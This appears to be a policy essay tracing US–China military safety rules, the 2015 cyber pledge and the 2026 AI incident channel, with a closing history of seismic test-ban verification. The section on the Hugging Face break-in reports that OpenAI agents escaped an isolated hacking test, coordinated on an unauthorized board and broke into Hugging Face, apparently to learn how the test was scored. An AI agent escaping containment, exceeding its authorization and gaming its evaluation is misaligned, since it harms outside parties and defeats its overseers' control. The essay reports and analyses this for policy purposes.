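In October 2023 Ely Ratner, the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, said there had been more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of US aircraft since the autumn of 2021, more than in the decade before. He put the total at nearly 300 counting intercepts of allied and partner aircraft. The intercepts he described included reckless manoeuvres, approaches that were too fast or too close, and the release of flares or chaff (metal strips that confuse radar).

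On these figures, risky intercepts of American aircraft rose at least fivefold, from fewer than 18 a year in the preceding decade to about 90 a year. The rules of 2014 and 2015 applied throughout the rise. Suspending the talks cannot have started it, because it began almost a year before Pelosi's visit and the two militaries held a maritime meeting in the December before the visit.

Ratner's count depends on what the Pentagon considers risky and on how often American aircraft fly near China. The South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative, a Beijing research group, has estimated that American reconnaissance aircraft make roughly 1,000 flights a year over the South China Sea. If all of Ratner's incidents had happened on such flights, about one flight in eleven would have met a risky intercept. This is a rough guide because his count covered a wider area, but it suggests that most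 flights did not meet one.

China mostly disputes who is to blame. In June 2016, nine months after the two countries agreed on rules for aircraft, a Chinese J-10 fighter approached an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane too fast over the East China Sea. The US command in the Pacific first blamed "improper airmanship", according to Roll Call's *U.S. Says Chinese Jet Executes ‘unsafe’ Intercept of U.S. Plane* (2016). China's defence ministry replied that Washington was "deliberately hyping up" the issue of its own close surveillance, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Shortly after Ratner spoke in 2023, the ministry released a video that it said showed an American destroyer harassing Chinese warships.

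The Chinese position had hardly changed by June 2026. According to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026), the Chinese military condemned "close-in reconnaissance and harassment" in its statement on a new round of maritime talks. It also accused unnamed countries of using freedom of navigation as a pretext for undermining China's sovereignty.

Newer American evidence is less precise. During 2024, American officials said that dangerous intercepts of their aircraft had become less common since President Biden met Xi in November 2023, but they gave no total comparable to Ratner's. If they were right, the improvement began about five months before the maritime talks resumed, so the presidents' meeting is a more likely cause than the talks. In April 2026, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that China had continued unsafe actions in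 the air and at sea, according to The Washington Times (2026). His examples were a laser that a Chinese ship aimed at a German aircraft and flares released near an Australian one. The US–China rules do not cover German or Australian forces.

The rules may have worked better at sea. In 2016 Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, said that most encounters with Chinese warships were professional. But two years later a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* near a reef that China claims. Chinese captains seem to follow the rules except when their government wants to challenge an American operation. A complaint at an annual review won't stop manoeuvres that a captain's superiors ordered.

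### Why Beijing withholds contact

American and Chinese officials disagree about what military contact is for. The Department of War's annual report on Chinese forces, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), concludes from China's record of cancelled meetings that Beijing uses contact to "punish or reward" Washington. In November 2024, for example, China refused to let its defence minister meet US defence secretary Lloyd Austin, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Late that year, it also ignored a request for a call with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

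Although a rival of China wrote this assessment, China's own explanations are fairly close to it. For years Chinese officers have named three obstacles to better military relations: US arms sales to Taiwan, American surveillance near China's coast, and a 1999 US law that restricts what Chinese officers may see on visits. They want Washington to remove these obstacles before contact deepens. In their view, political concessions come first and produce the trust that safety measures depend on, which is the reverse of the order in the building-block theory.

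Many Chinese officials also think safety rules encourage the behaviour that makes the rules necessary. American diplomats say their Chinese counterparts compare such rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, asked why all these incidents happened near China and none near other countries, and advised foreign forces to "mind your own business".

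This objection rests partly on a legal dispute. A coastal state has economic rights in a zone extending 200 nautical miles from its shore. The United States and most other countries hold that foreign forces may sail, fly and gather intelligence in that zone, but China claims a right to restrict military surveillance there. The EP-3 was well outside Chinese airspace but inside the zone when it collided with Wang's fighter. The maritime agreement covers forces operating "in accordance with international law", which each side can interpret in its own favour.

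To illustrate the seat-belt argument with invented numbers, suppose American aircraft make 1,000 flights a year near China, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of a collision. On average, there would be a collision every 20 years. If better rules halved the risk per flight and the number of flights stayed the same, the average would become one every 40 years. But if Washington felt safe enough to double its flights, the average would return to one every 20 years, and China would face twice as much surveillance.

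There is little sign that the 2014 rules led the United States to fly much more near China. The argument holds even without such an increase, because danger is one of the few tools China has for discouraging flights it cannot legally forbid. A rule that American aircraft may fly safely near China is shallow for the United States, in Downs and his colleagues' sense, but deeper for China, which must give up a form of pressure to obey it. The American and Soviet navies followed each other around the world, so each had more to gain from mutual restraint.

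Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, opposed a US–China version of the 1972 naval agreement. He thought the dangerous encounters came from China's rejection of American rights at sea, so more rules would not help. The rise in intercepts after 2021 supports his view. But China might have behaved worse without the existing rules, which at least give American officers an agreed text to cite when they complain.

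Another reason for silence is that Chinese officers have little authority to speak for their government in a crisis. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi chairs, and the defence minister does not command troops. In 2021 Austin asked to speak to Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the commission who had more influence over operations. Beijing offered the minister instead, and the two sides disagreed for months over who should talk to whom.

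China's regional commanders were no easier to reach. Admiral John Aquilino, who led American forces in the region, said in October 2023 that he had been asking for two and a half years to speak to the commanders responsible for Taiwan and the South China Sea. China had accepted none of his requests, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Since then Xi has removed many senior officers in a campaign against disloyalty and corruption, which gives those who remain good reason to wait for orders before telling an American admiral anything.

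Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy in Biden's White House, said in 2021 that on the few occasions when Washington had used a hotline to Beijing, it had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours". It is hard to tell from outside whether such calls go unanswered in protest or because officers lack the authority to answer. If officers lack authority, the leadership could allow a duty officer to take calls and confirm basic facts, but that would not help if the leadership had chosen not to answer.

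Frequent refusals to answer also make a real warning harder to recognize. Suppose Washington sees Chinese aircraft massing near Taiwan and puts the chance of an attack at 10 percent. Suppose Chinese officers would answer 20 percent of calls if they were planning an attack. If they would answer 90 percent of calls when no attack was planned, an unanswered call would raise the estimated chance of an attack to about 47 percent. If they would answer only 30 percent, it would raise the estimate to just 11 percent. In the second case Washington is less likely to panic, but it also learns almost nothing from an unanswered call.

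### The revival since 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The maritime talks resumed in Honolulu in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In September 2024 the new American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Samuel Paparo, held a video call over the defence link with the Chinese commander responsible for the South China Sea, which his predecessor, Aquilino, had never managed to arrange.

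The most recent maritime meeting took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, while Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen. The Chinese navy said the two sides had reviewed a year's compliance with the rules for encounters and agreed on topics for 2027 (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026). US Indo-Pacific Command described "discussions between operators" on how to reduce unsafe encounters (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026).

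These talks now seem sturdier than they were in 2022. In November 2024, China refused a meeting with Austin in protest, but its officers still attended both a maritime working group and the yearly meeting of senior officers that month. In December 2025, Washington announced an arms package for Taiwan worth about $11 billion. China punished American defence companies and held exercises around the island, but the maritime talks went ahead in Hawaii the following May.

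The Department of War thinks China values contact between working-level officials as a way to judge American intentions and influence American behaviour. If so, Beijing loses something whenever it cancels a meeting, which gives it a reason to protest in other ways.

It is harder to tell what the meetings achieve. In November 2025 officers discussed "typical cases" of encounters, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. The American and Soviet navies did much the same at their reviews, and discussing individual cases can correct a careless pilot. But American public statements reveal very little. DVIDS's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025) describes the November meeting in almost the same words that U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) used for the next meeting, in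 May, and for the one in Shanghai. None of the three announcements mentions a change in the rules or in either side's conduct.

The two militaries also have a working group on crisis communication, which first met by video in October 2020 and did not meet again for four years. It held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Officials discussed extra channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

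At their September summit, where they also agreed on the AI incident channel, the two governments promised to speed up this work. Xinhua reported that the militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that he saw the emphasis on such mechanisms as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

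The memorandum was then delayed in Washington. According to Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting, Beijing had proposed it and was eager to sign, but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department could not agree on how much it should cover. In early December the Korea Times still described progress as slow. In 2022 and 2023, by contrast, Washington wanted to talk and Beijing did not.

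Experts cited in the same Kommersant article thought the existing mechanisms were suited to accidents between ships and aircraft but too limited for a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan. Neither has happened since the revival. The 2025 arms package was a fair test of the maritime talks, but neither side had lost a ship or a pilot.

### Whether any agreement led to a more demanding one

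The best evidence for the building-block theory is that the rules for encounters expanded over time. In 1998 the two militaries agreed only to meet. In 2014 they signed a memorandum with rules for ships, and ten months later they added rules for aircraft. The negotiators had planned for such additions by putting the detailed rules in annexes, which could be added without reopening the memorandum. The maritime forum also gave the two militaries a place to review the new rules each year.

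The link between the 1998 and 2014 agreements is weaker. Sixteen years separate them, and Xi proposed the 2014 memoranda to President Obama at a summit in June 2013. A more immediate reason to finish them came in August 2014, when a Chinese fighter flew within about 20 feet of an American patrol plane and rolled over it. Much of the text on ships came from the Qingdao code, which many countries had negotiated. Without the 1998 forum, the two governments could probably have reached the same rules, though they would have needed to set up a review.

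Summits and state visits explain the timing of most of these agreements better than earlier agreements do. The two 1998 agreements came between a visit by Jiang to Washington and one by Clinton to Beijing. Obama and Xi announced the 2014 memoranda at a summit in Beijing, and the 2015 annexes accompanied Xi's state visit to Washington. The promise of a crisis memorandum came out of another state visit. Leaders want agreements to sign on such occasions, and military safety is one of the easier subjects to agree on.

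Several proposed extensions stalled. In 2015 the American and Chinese coast guards promised to work towards rules like those for the navies, but they do not appear to have agreed on any. This is a large gap, because China often uses its coast guard to press its claims in the South China Sea. American officials also wanted each side to warn the other before launching a long-range missile. China had signed such an agreement with Russia in 2009, so it had no objection in principle. China told Washington before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, though it had no duty to.

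None of the agreements has led to a limit on either side's forces. China's nuclear arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads, according to Defense Intelligence Agency testimony from April 2026. The two countries held rare talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China suspended further nuclear talks in July 2024, citing arms sales to Taiwan, but its officers still met the Americans that November to discuss how ships should pass each other.

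The crisis memorandum could be stricter than its predecessors if it required each side to answer within a fixed time and named officers with the authority to do so. Each government could then see immediately whether the other was complying. Beijing would have to stop refusing to answer as a form of protest, as it has before, and both governments would have to let officers speak before their leaders had decided what to say.

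## From the 2015 cyber agreement to the 2026 AI incident channel

On 25 September 2015, during the state visit that also produced the rules for military aircraft, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. The White House announced the AI incident channel exactly eleven years later. The cyber agreement is probably the channel's closest precedent, because it relied on regular talks and a hotline to deal with attacks that are hard to trace.

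### The cyber pledge

The pledge covered the theft of trade secrets and other confidential business information, but not ordinary spying. Earlier in 2015, the US government discovered that hackers whom American officials linked to China had stolen records on about 22 million people from its personnel office. The pledge would not have prohibited that theft, because the hackers seem to have been collecting intelligence rather than helping Chinese companies.

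Each government also promised to respond promptly when the other asked for help investigating malicious online activity. Ministers were to meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded, and officials could use a hotline if a request stalled. The White House fact sheet named the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security as the American chairs. China was to appoint a lead official of ministerial rank.

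The threat of sanctions probably did more than earlier talks to bring about the 2015 agreement. The two governments had set up a working group on cyber security in 2013, but China suspended it in May 2014 after the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In August 2015 the Washington Post reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. About two weeks before his state visit, Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate.

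### Why Chinese intrusions fell

The American security company FireEye examined 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), it found that the number of intrusions active each month had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

The decline began around mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed it to Xi's reorganization of the armed forces and tighter control over state hackers, the exposure of Chinese operations by private researchers and American prosecutors, and Washington's threats of sanctions. The pledge may have reinforced the decline, but it can't have started it.

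FireEye also warned that the remaining intrusions were more focused and often still succeeded. CrowdStrike, another security company, said it had blocked hackers linked to the Chinese government from breaking into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge.

Part of the fall in FireEye's count could be due to Chinese groups hiding their intrusions better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these groups carried out 120 intrusions a month in 2013 and FireEye detected half of them. If the true number then fell to 60 and FireEye detected only one in six, its count would drop from 60 to 10, or by 83 percent, even though intrusions had fallen by only half.

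American officials later said China had broken the pledge. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying for the United States, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behaviour had worsened over the past year. This suggests he thought China had complied better before. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking companies that run other firms' computer networks. They said the men worked with China's Ministry of State Security and that the hacking campaign had begun by 2014, so the pledge had apparently not interrupted it. China denied the charges.

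By then the two governments no longer had a forum for such complaints. Ministers had met three times between December 2015 and December 2016, but the Trump administration replaced their dialogue with a new one on law enforcement and cyber security. The new dialogue reaffirmed the pledge in October 2017 and never met again. Washington therefore made its accusations in public, during a trade war, against men who were unlikely to stand trial. The situation resembled the problem Iklé described, because American investigators had detected the violation but their government had no obvious way to make China regret it.

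The pledge spread to other countries more easily than it expanded to other kinds of hacking. Britain obtained a similar promise from China within a month, and the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, endorsed the principle that November. American and Chinese officials had also reportedly discussed promising not to attack each other's power grids and other critical infrastructure in peacetime, but their final text only welcomed a report by United Nations experts that recommended such restraint. In February 2024 American agencies said Chinese hackers had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently preparing for sabotage in a future crisis. China denied this accusation too.

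### From Woodside to Lima

On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Two weeks earlier, both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the dangers of advanced AI issued at a summit in Britain. The cyber agreement seems to have contributed nothing to the AI talks. Diplomats and White House staff arranged them, whereas police and security ministries had run the cybercrime dialogue.

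The Woodside promise led directly to a meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department met a Chinese delegation led by Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's North American department. They talked for a day and issued no joint statement. The American side complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side about American restrictions. The two governments never held a second round. The meeting achieved so little that its link to the Woodside promise hardly supports the building-block theory.

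In March of that year, China also co-sponsored an American UN resolution on safe AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. This looks a little like Osgood's exchange of small concessions, except that neither government took any risk.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that policy in 2022, so the statement required no change in US policy. Sullivan says the negotiations took more than a year, so they must have begun around the time of Woodside, well before Geneva. The Geneva talks therefore can't have started the negotiations, but they may have given American officials another chance to press the point.

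The Lima statement also did not cover much of what AI might do in a nuclear crisis. An automated warning system could wrongly report an attack, leaving a president ten minutes to respond. The president would still make the decision, as the statement requires, but would be relying on a false warning.

### The pause and the Mythos alarm

Biden left office nine weeks after the Lima meeting, and the talks stopped. In February 2025, China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, but the United States refused to. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October and agreed on a trade truce. The Chinese account of the meeting listed AI as a possible area of cooperation, along with telephone fraud and infectious disease.

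The agreements reached at Woodside in 2023 and Lima in 2024 depended on a president's continued interest because the leaders created no office and set no date for further meetings. By contrast, the American and Soviet navies kept meeting through the invasion of Afghanistan because their agreement required a yearly review and gave each navy someone to call.

In the spring of 2026, before Trump's May visit to Beijing, the two governments returned to the subject, most likely because of alarm about Claude Mythos, a new model. The trade truce was already about six months old, so it explains the timing less well. But without the truce, there might have been no visit during which to raise the idea.

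The Beijing summit produced only a plan for talks on AI. Trump and Xi went further on economic relations, chartering a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment to manage them, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability in which they were supposed to be isolated. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. METR thought the attackers were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

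Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the agents had instead entered the computers of a Chinese port, and Beijing had called Washington on 14 July, an honest American official would have denied knowing anything about it. When the truth came out six days later, Beijing might have concluded that the official had lied.

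Officials had been exploring a channel since the spring, before the incident gave them an example of what the channel might be for. Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks including unruly agents and cyberattacks by groups outside government control, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. LaRoche's later case for the channel also started from the OpenAI break-ins.

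### The first dialogue and the September agreement

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, during their eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the wider consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive", a phrase Chinese officials use for many meetings. Berkowitz reported that Bessent focused on the incident channel.

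The two governments placed the new AI dialogue under their existing trade talks, which had nothing to do with the earlier AI accords. The officials who had met in Geneva did not lead the new dialogue, and the agenda had moved from general risks to emergencies. Using the trade talks let the governments start the dialogue quickly, because the teams already knew each other and met often. But if the trade truce collapses, the AI dialogue could end too.

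Trump showed little interest in new limits on AI. Before the summit, he wrote that AI would be "a big topic of discussion" but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He added that this was China's position too. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

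The two governments described the result in separate texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
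| The channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The difference in names could matter because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any human. Someone reading the American text literally might think the channel didn't cover today's agents. But Trump uses the term for all AI, and the White House said Xi had agreed to use it. The difference in dates gave Washington slightly more freedom, since a meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one.

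The more serious problem is what both texts leave out:

- what counts as an incident
- which office answers on each side, and how quickly
- what each government must tell the other

Deciding which incidents to report is difficult even between friendly governments. Suppose American AI agents gain unauthorized access to Chinese computers 500 times a year, and two of them are serious cases. If Washington had to report every case, the Chinese duty officer would hear about ten a week and might treat a serious one as routine. If Washington had to report only cases that caused physical damage, the warning would come too late to prevent the damage.

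It is also unclear which American official would answer a call. Bessent runs the American side of the dialogue, but the Treasury does not test AI models or investigate most hacking. The main US government office for testing advanced models is in the Commerce Department. By November, according to CNA, Bessent was quarrelling with that department over chip exports. A Chinese official calling about a runaway agent would need someone who could contact its developer within minutes.

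Information sharing is the hardest of the three to settle. To show that an intrusion was an accident, a government might have to reveal what its agents had been told to do, how they escaped and what they copied, all of which a rival could use. An American company might also refuse to hand over its records, and neither text mentions any duties for companies.

In 2015, the two governments decided who would lead their cyber dialogue and how often it would meet, and agreed that it would review slow responses. The 2026 texts contain less of this detail, even though American officials had been exploring a channel for months. Officials could add it later, as the two militaries did with their annexes on encounters. But the cyber dialogue faded within two years despite its more detailed terms, so adding detail would not guarantee that the AI channel lasts.

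### Chip curbs in the week of the Shenzhen summit

Bessent described the next stage in a speech in New York on 10 November. Besides the exchange of testing methods, he expected the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two countries would need to manage new kinds of risk as the technology advanced. This is about as close as the Trump administration has come to the building-block theory, but Bessent did not mention any limits.

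Six days later the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries. CNA reported that exporters would need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States were exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

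China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi went ahead with the summit and greeted Trump at the airport. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, suggested in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that he did so because Beijing saw Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls. Trump had put off some tougher chip limits before the trip, telling reporters that insulting China just before arriving was unwise.

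The Treasury helped draft the latest curbs, so the official in charge of working with China to reduce AI risks also helped restrict China's access to the hardware that AI needs. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times (2026) that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Trump expressed a similar view on 20 November, when he said he thought the two countries could build safeguards together but added, "Whoever wins SI wins."

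### What the leaders added in Shenzhen

In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI and repeated that AI must stay under human control. Only Bessent mentioned the understanding about military operations, in a television interview the next day. Centrum.cz reported that China's foreign ministry did not mention any limit on military systems.

As described, the Shenzhen understanding goes further than the Lima statement, since it would apply to any major military operation and not only to the use of nuclear weapons. But both governments published the Lima statement after long negotiations over its wording, while there is only one official's description of the Shenzhen understanding. The leaders may be aiming for more than they did at Lima, but they seem less committed.

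Whether Lima helped is uncertain. Xi had already accepted the principle of human control over nuclear weapons in Lima, so he probably conceded little by expressing a similar view about other operations. But Trump's officials have shown little interest in Biden's diplomacy, and fear of autonomous agents after a summer of break-ins could have led both leaders to the same view without Lima.

On the same day, Trump and Xi met Russian President Vladimir Putin in their first three-way summit. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 declaration about nuclear war. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the three leaders' declaration set out no steps towards limiting arsenals.

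The declaration would have been a natural place to extend the Lima statement to Russia, which had opposed similar language before, but the Arms Control Association's account of it mentions no promise to do so. We might expect such a promise if narrow agreements between two rivals readily spread to a third.

More encouragingly, Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's long-standing position that it won't join arms control with the United States and Russia until they make deep cuts. Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". But a Chinese analyst told Global Times that three-way negotiations were neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal was so much smaller. In any case, the new dialogue would more obviously build on the nuclear talks that China suspended in 2024 than on the AI accords.

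### Where the dialogue and channel stood in early December

It is unclear whether the AI exchange due in November took place. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and had been discussing the agenda and participants in person and online. By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of a meeting, though officials could have held the talks quietly or by video.

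The Korea Times suggested that the White House might have meant the Shenzhen summit when it promised an exchange by November, in which case Washington could say it had kept its promise. But five days after the summit, a caption in Caixin, a Chinese financial news outlet, still gave November as the date of the next dialogue. The caption accompanied an opinion article by Gilad Abiri (2026), who wanted the two governments to address next what developers must do before releasing a system. This would be a larger step than a telephone line, because it concerns how companies build AI as well as what happens after an accident.

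There is no public sign that the AI incident channel is operating. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report on Bessent's speech by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the two countries were still setting it up. Neither government seems to have announced an opening date, a test call or the names of the offices involved.

The delay in opening the AI channel is not yet suspicious. The Board of Trade began operating at the end of September, according to UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks*, just over four months after the leaders agreed to create it. If the AI channel took as long, it would open around the end of January 2027. The board held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its farm group met in Beijing later that month. The farm meeting and the naval talks held in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit suggest that the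 chip dispute had not stopped official contact in general, so it would be harder to blame the dispute if the two governments stayed silent about AI.

But relations were getting worse. On 30 November China announced export controls, effective 29 December, on some kinds of walking robot and their parts. The next day its commerce ministry complained that American measures, including the new limits on chips and remote computing, departed from what the two leaders had agreed. UDN reported that the ministry also objected to Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups for allegedly stealing trade secrets. Trade-secret theft was still a source of dispute eleven years after Obama and Xi promised not to support it through hacking.

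Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investment site's summary of South China Morning Post reporting, lists AI regulation among their topics, along with trade and Taiwan. It mentions tariffs as a possible result but no expected agreement on AI. Trade is the more urgent subject because the trade truce expires on 10 January.

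A modest result in Miami could be useful. The two leaders could name the offices at each end of the channel and set a date for a test call, which would commit them to very little but show that someone was there to answer. They could also promise to keep the channel open if the truce lapsed. Otherwise the channel may first be needed during a trade war, and Beijing has often declined calls at such times.

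## Whether joint technical work opens the way to verified limits

Any limit on AI would need an agreed way to measure what is being limited, and the United States and China don't have one. One version of the building-block theory holds that scientists from rival countries can develop such methods together, years before politicians want a limit. Their governments don't have to trust each other, because the work is meant to let each check the other. The best evidence for this view comes from the seismologists who learned to monitor underground nuclear tests. American and Chinese weapons laboratories tried something similar in the 1990s, but their effort ended amid accusations of spying.

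### Measuring underground explosions

The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor such tests about as well as American negotiators had wanted in 1963, yet governments made little progress towards a complete ban. Sweden proposed that experts at least study the technical questions. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, according to Console's *The GSE Story*. Its members, mostly seismologists, had to specify a global network of stations, a quick way to send data, and centres to process it, but did not negotiate a treaty.

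The group met once or twice a year for two decades, and more than 50 countries took part. In a 1984 trial, national stations exchanged basic measurements, such as a tremor's arrival time and strength, over the network that weather services use. The trial went ahead even though the Soviet Union had walked out of nuclear arms talks the year before. In a report to the Conference on Disarmament, the group said its practical tests had produced "previously unavailable" technical information on many parts of the system. Governments could now see how a global data exchange would work in practice.

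A separate dispute concerned the size of Soviet tests. In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved it. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Seismometers record an explosion's magnitude, and converting that into a yield requires knowing how well the rock carries seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries them better than the rock under the American site in Nevada.

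To illustrate with round numbers, suppose that magnitude rises by 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield, and that a Soviet test registers 0.4 higher than an American test of the same size. Analysts who did not correct enough for the rock would then mistake a legal Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons for a violation.

| Correction for the rock | Estimated yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
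| None | About 470 kilotons |
| 0.2 | About 270 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |

American officials did make a correction, but many seismologists thought it was too small.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic monitoring stations near both countries' test sites. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that by mid-July American scientists had placed about a dozen seismic devices in the hills of Kazakhstan. This was the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site, and it let the scientists study up close how the local rock carried seismic waves. They could not measure Soviet tests, because Moscow insisted that they switch off the instruments during each one.

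In their Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko say it broke the deadlock in official talks by showing that monitoring worked and that the American accusations were mistaken. They probably give the project too much credit. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet testing in August 1985 and wanted the Americans to stop too, so he had good reason to welcome foreign scientists. In October 1986 Reagan promised to seek approval of the 1974 treaty, partly because the House of Representatives was trying to cut off money for most tests. But neither leader's change of position could establish how large the Soviet tests had been.

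In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each set off a nuclear explosion at their own test site while the other's scientists measured it there. The Americans favoured a method that used a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed indicated the yield. Distant seismometers recorded the same explosions, so each side could compare the seismic signal from the other's test site with a yield it had measured on site.

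In June 1990, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The rules let each side make on-site measurements of any nuclear test planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 that September, 16 years after Nixon had signed it. The last Soviet test took place in October and the treaty came into force in December, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet test under its rules.

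The Acronym Institute records that negotiations on a comprehensive test ban began in 1994 under a mandate that required negotiators to take the Group of Scientific Experts' work into account. The group was already planning its third trial, which *GSETT 3* (1994) describes as an unprecedented global effort to test the seismic monitoring system under realistic conditions. The trial began running at full scale in January 1995, so negotiators could base the treaty's seismic monitoring on a system that was already operating. They finished negotiating in 1996.

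The treaty relies on detecting seismic waves, radioactive particles, sound in the air and sound in the sea. According to Ringdal (1996), seismic monitoring was the most developed of these four methods, largely because of the group's work. Ringdal had been the group's scientific secretary, and seismology also had a head start from earthquake research. Even so, the comparison with the other methods suggests that two decades of joint work saved the negotiators time.

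The monitoring network detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, although the explosion was smaller than a kiloton. The network has been useful even though the treaty is not in force. NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* explains that a commission in Vienna is preparing for the treaty to take effect. But when the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, many opponents said that nobody could verify it. Some also wanted to keep the option of testing American weapons, and better seismology could not have changed that.

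### Exchanges between weapons laboratories

Los Alamos, the American laboratory that developed the atomic bomb, had informal contacts with Chinese nuclear scientists from the late 1970s. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), by the laboratory's director from 1986 to 1997, recounts how these contacts grew. In 1990 five Americans, three of them with links to intelligence, toured China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Four years later a Chinese delegation asked to see the Nevada test site in return, but the US Department of Energy refused.

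American visitors learned about the geology and depth of China's test tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese nuclear tests more precisely, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The 1988 experiment had given the United States and the Soviet Union similar knowledge of each other's tests, but only the Americans gained such knowledge from the visits to China.

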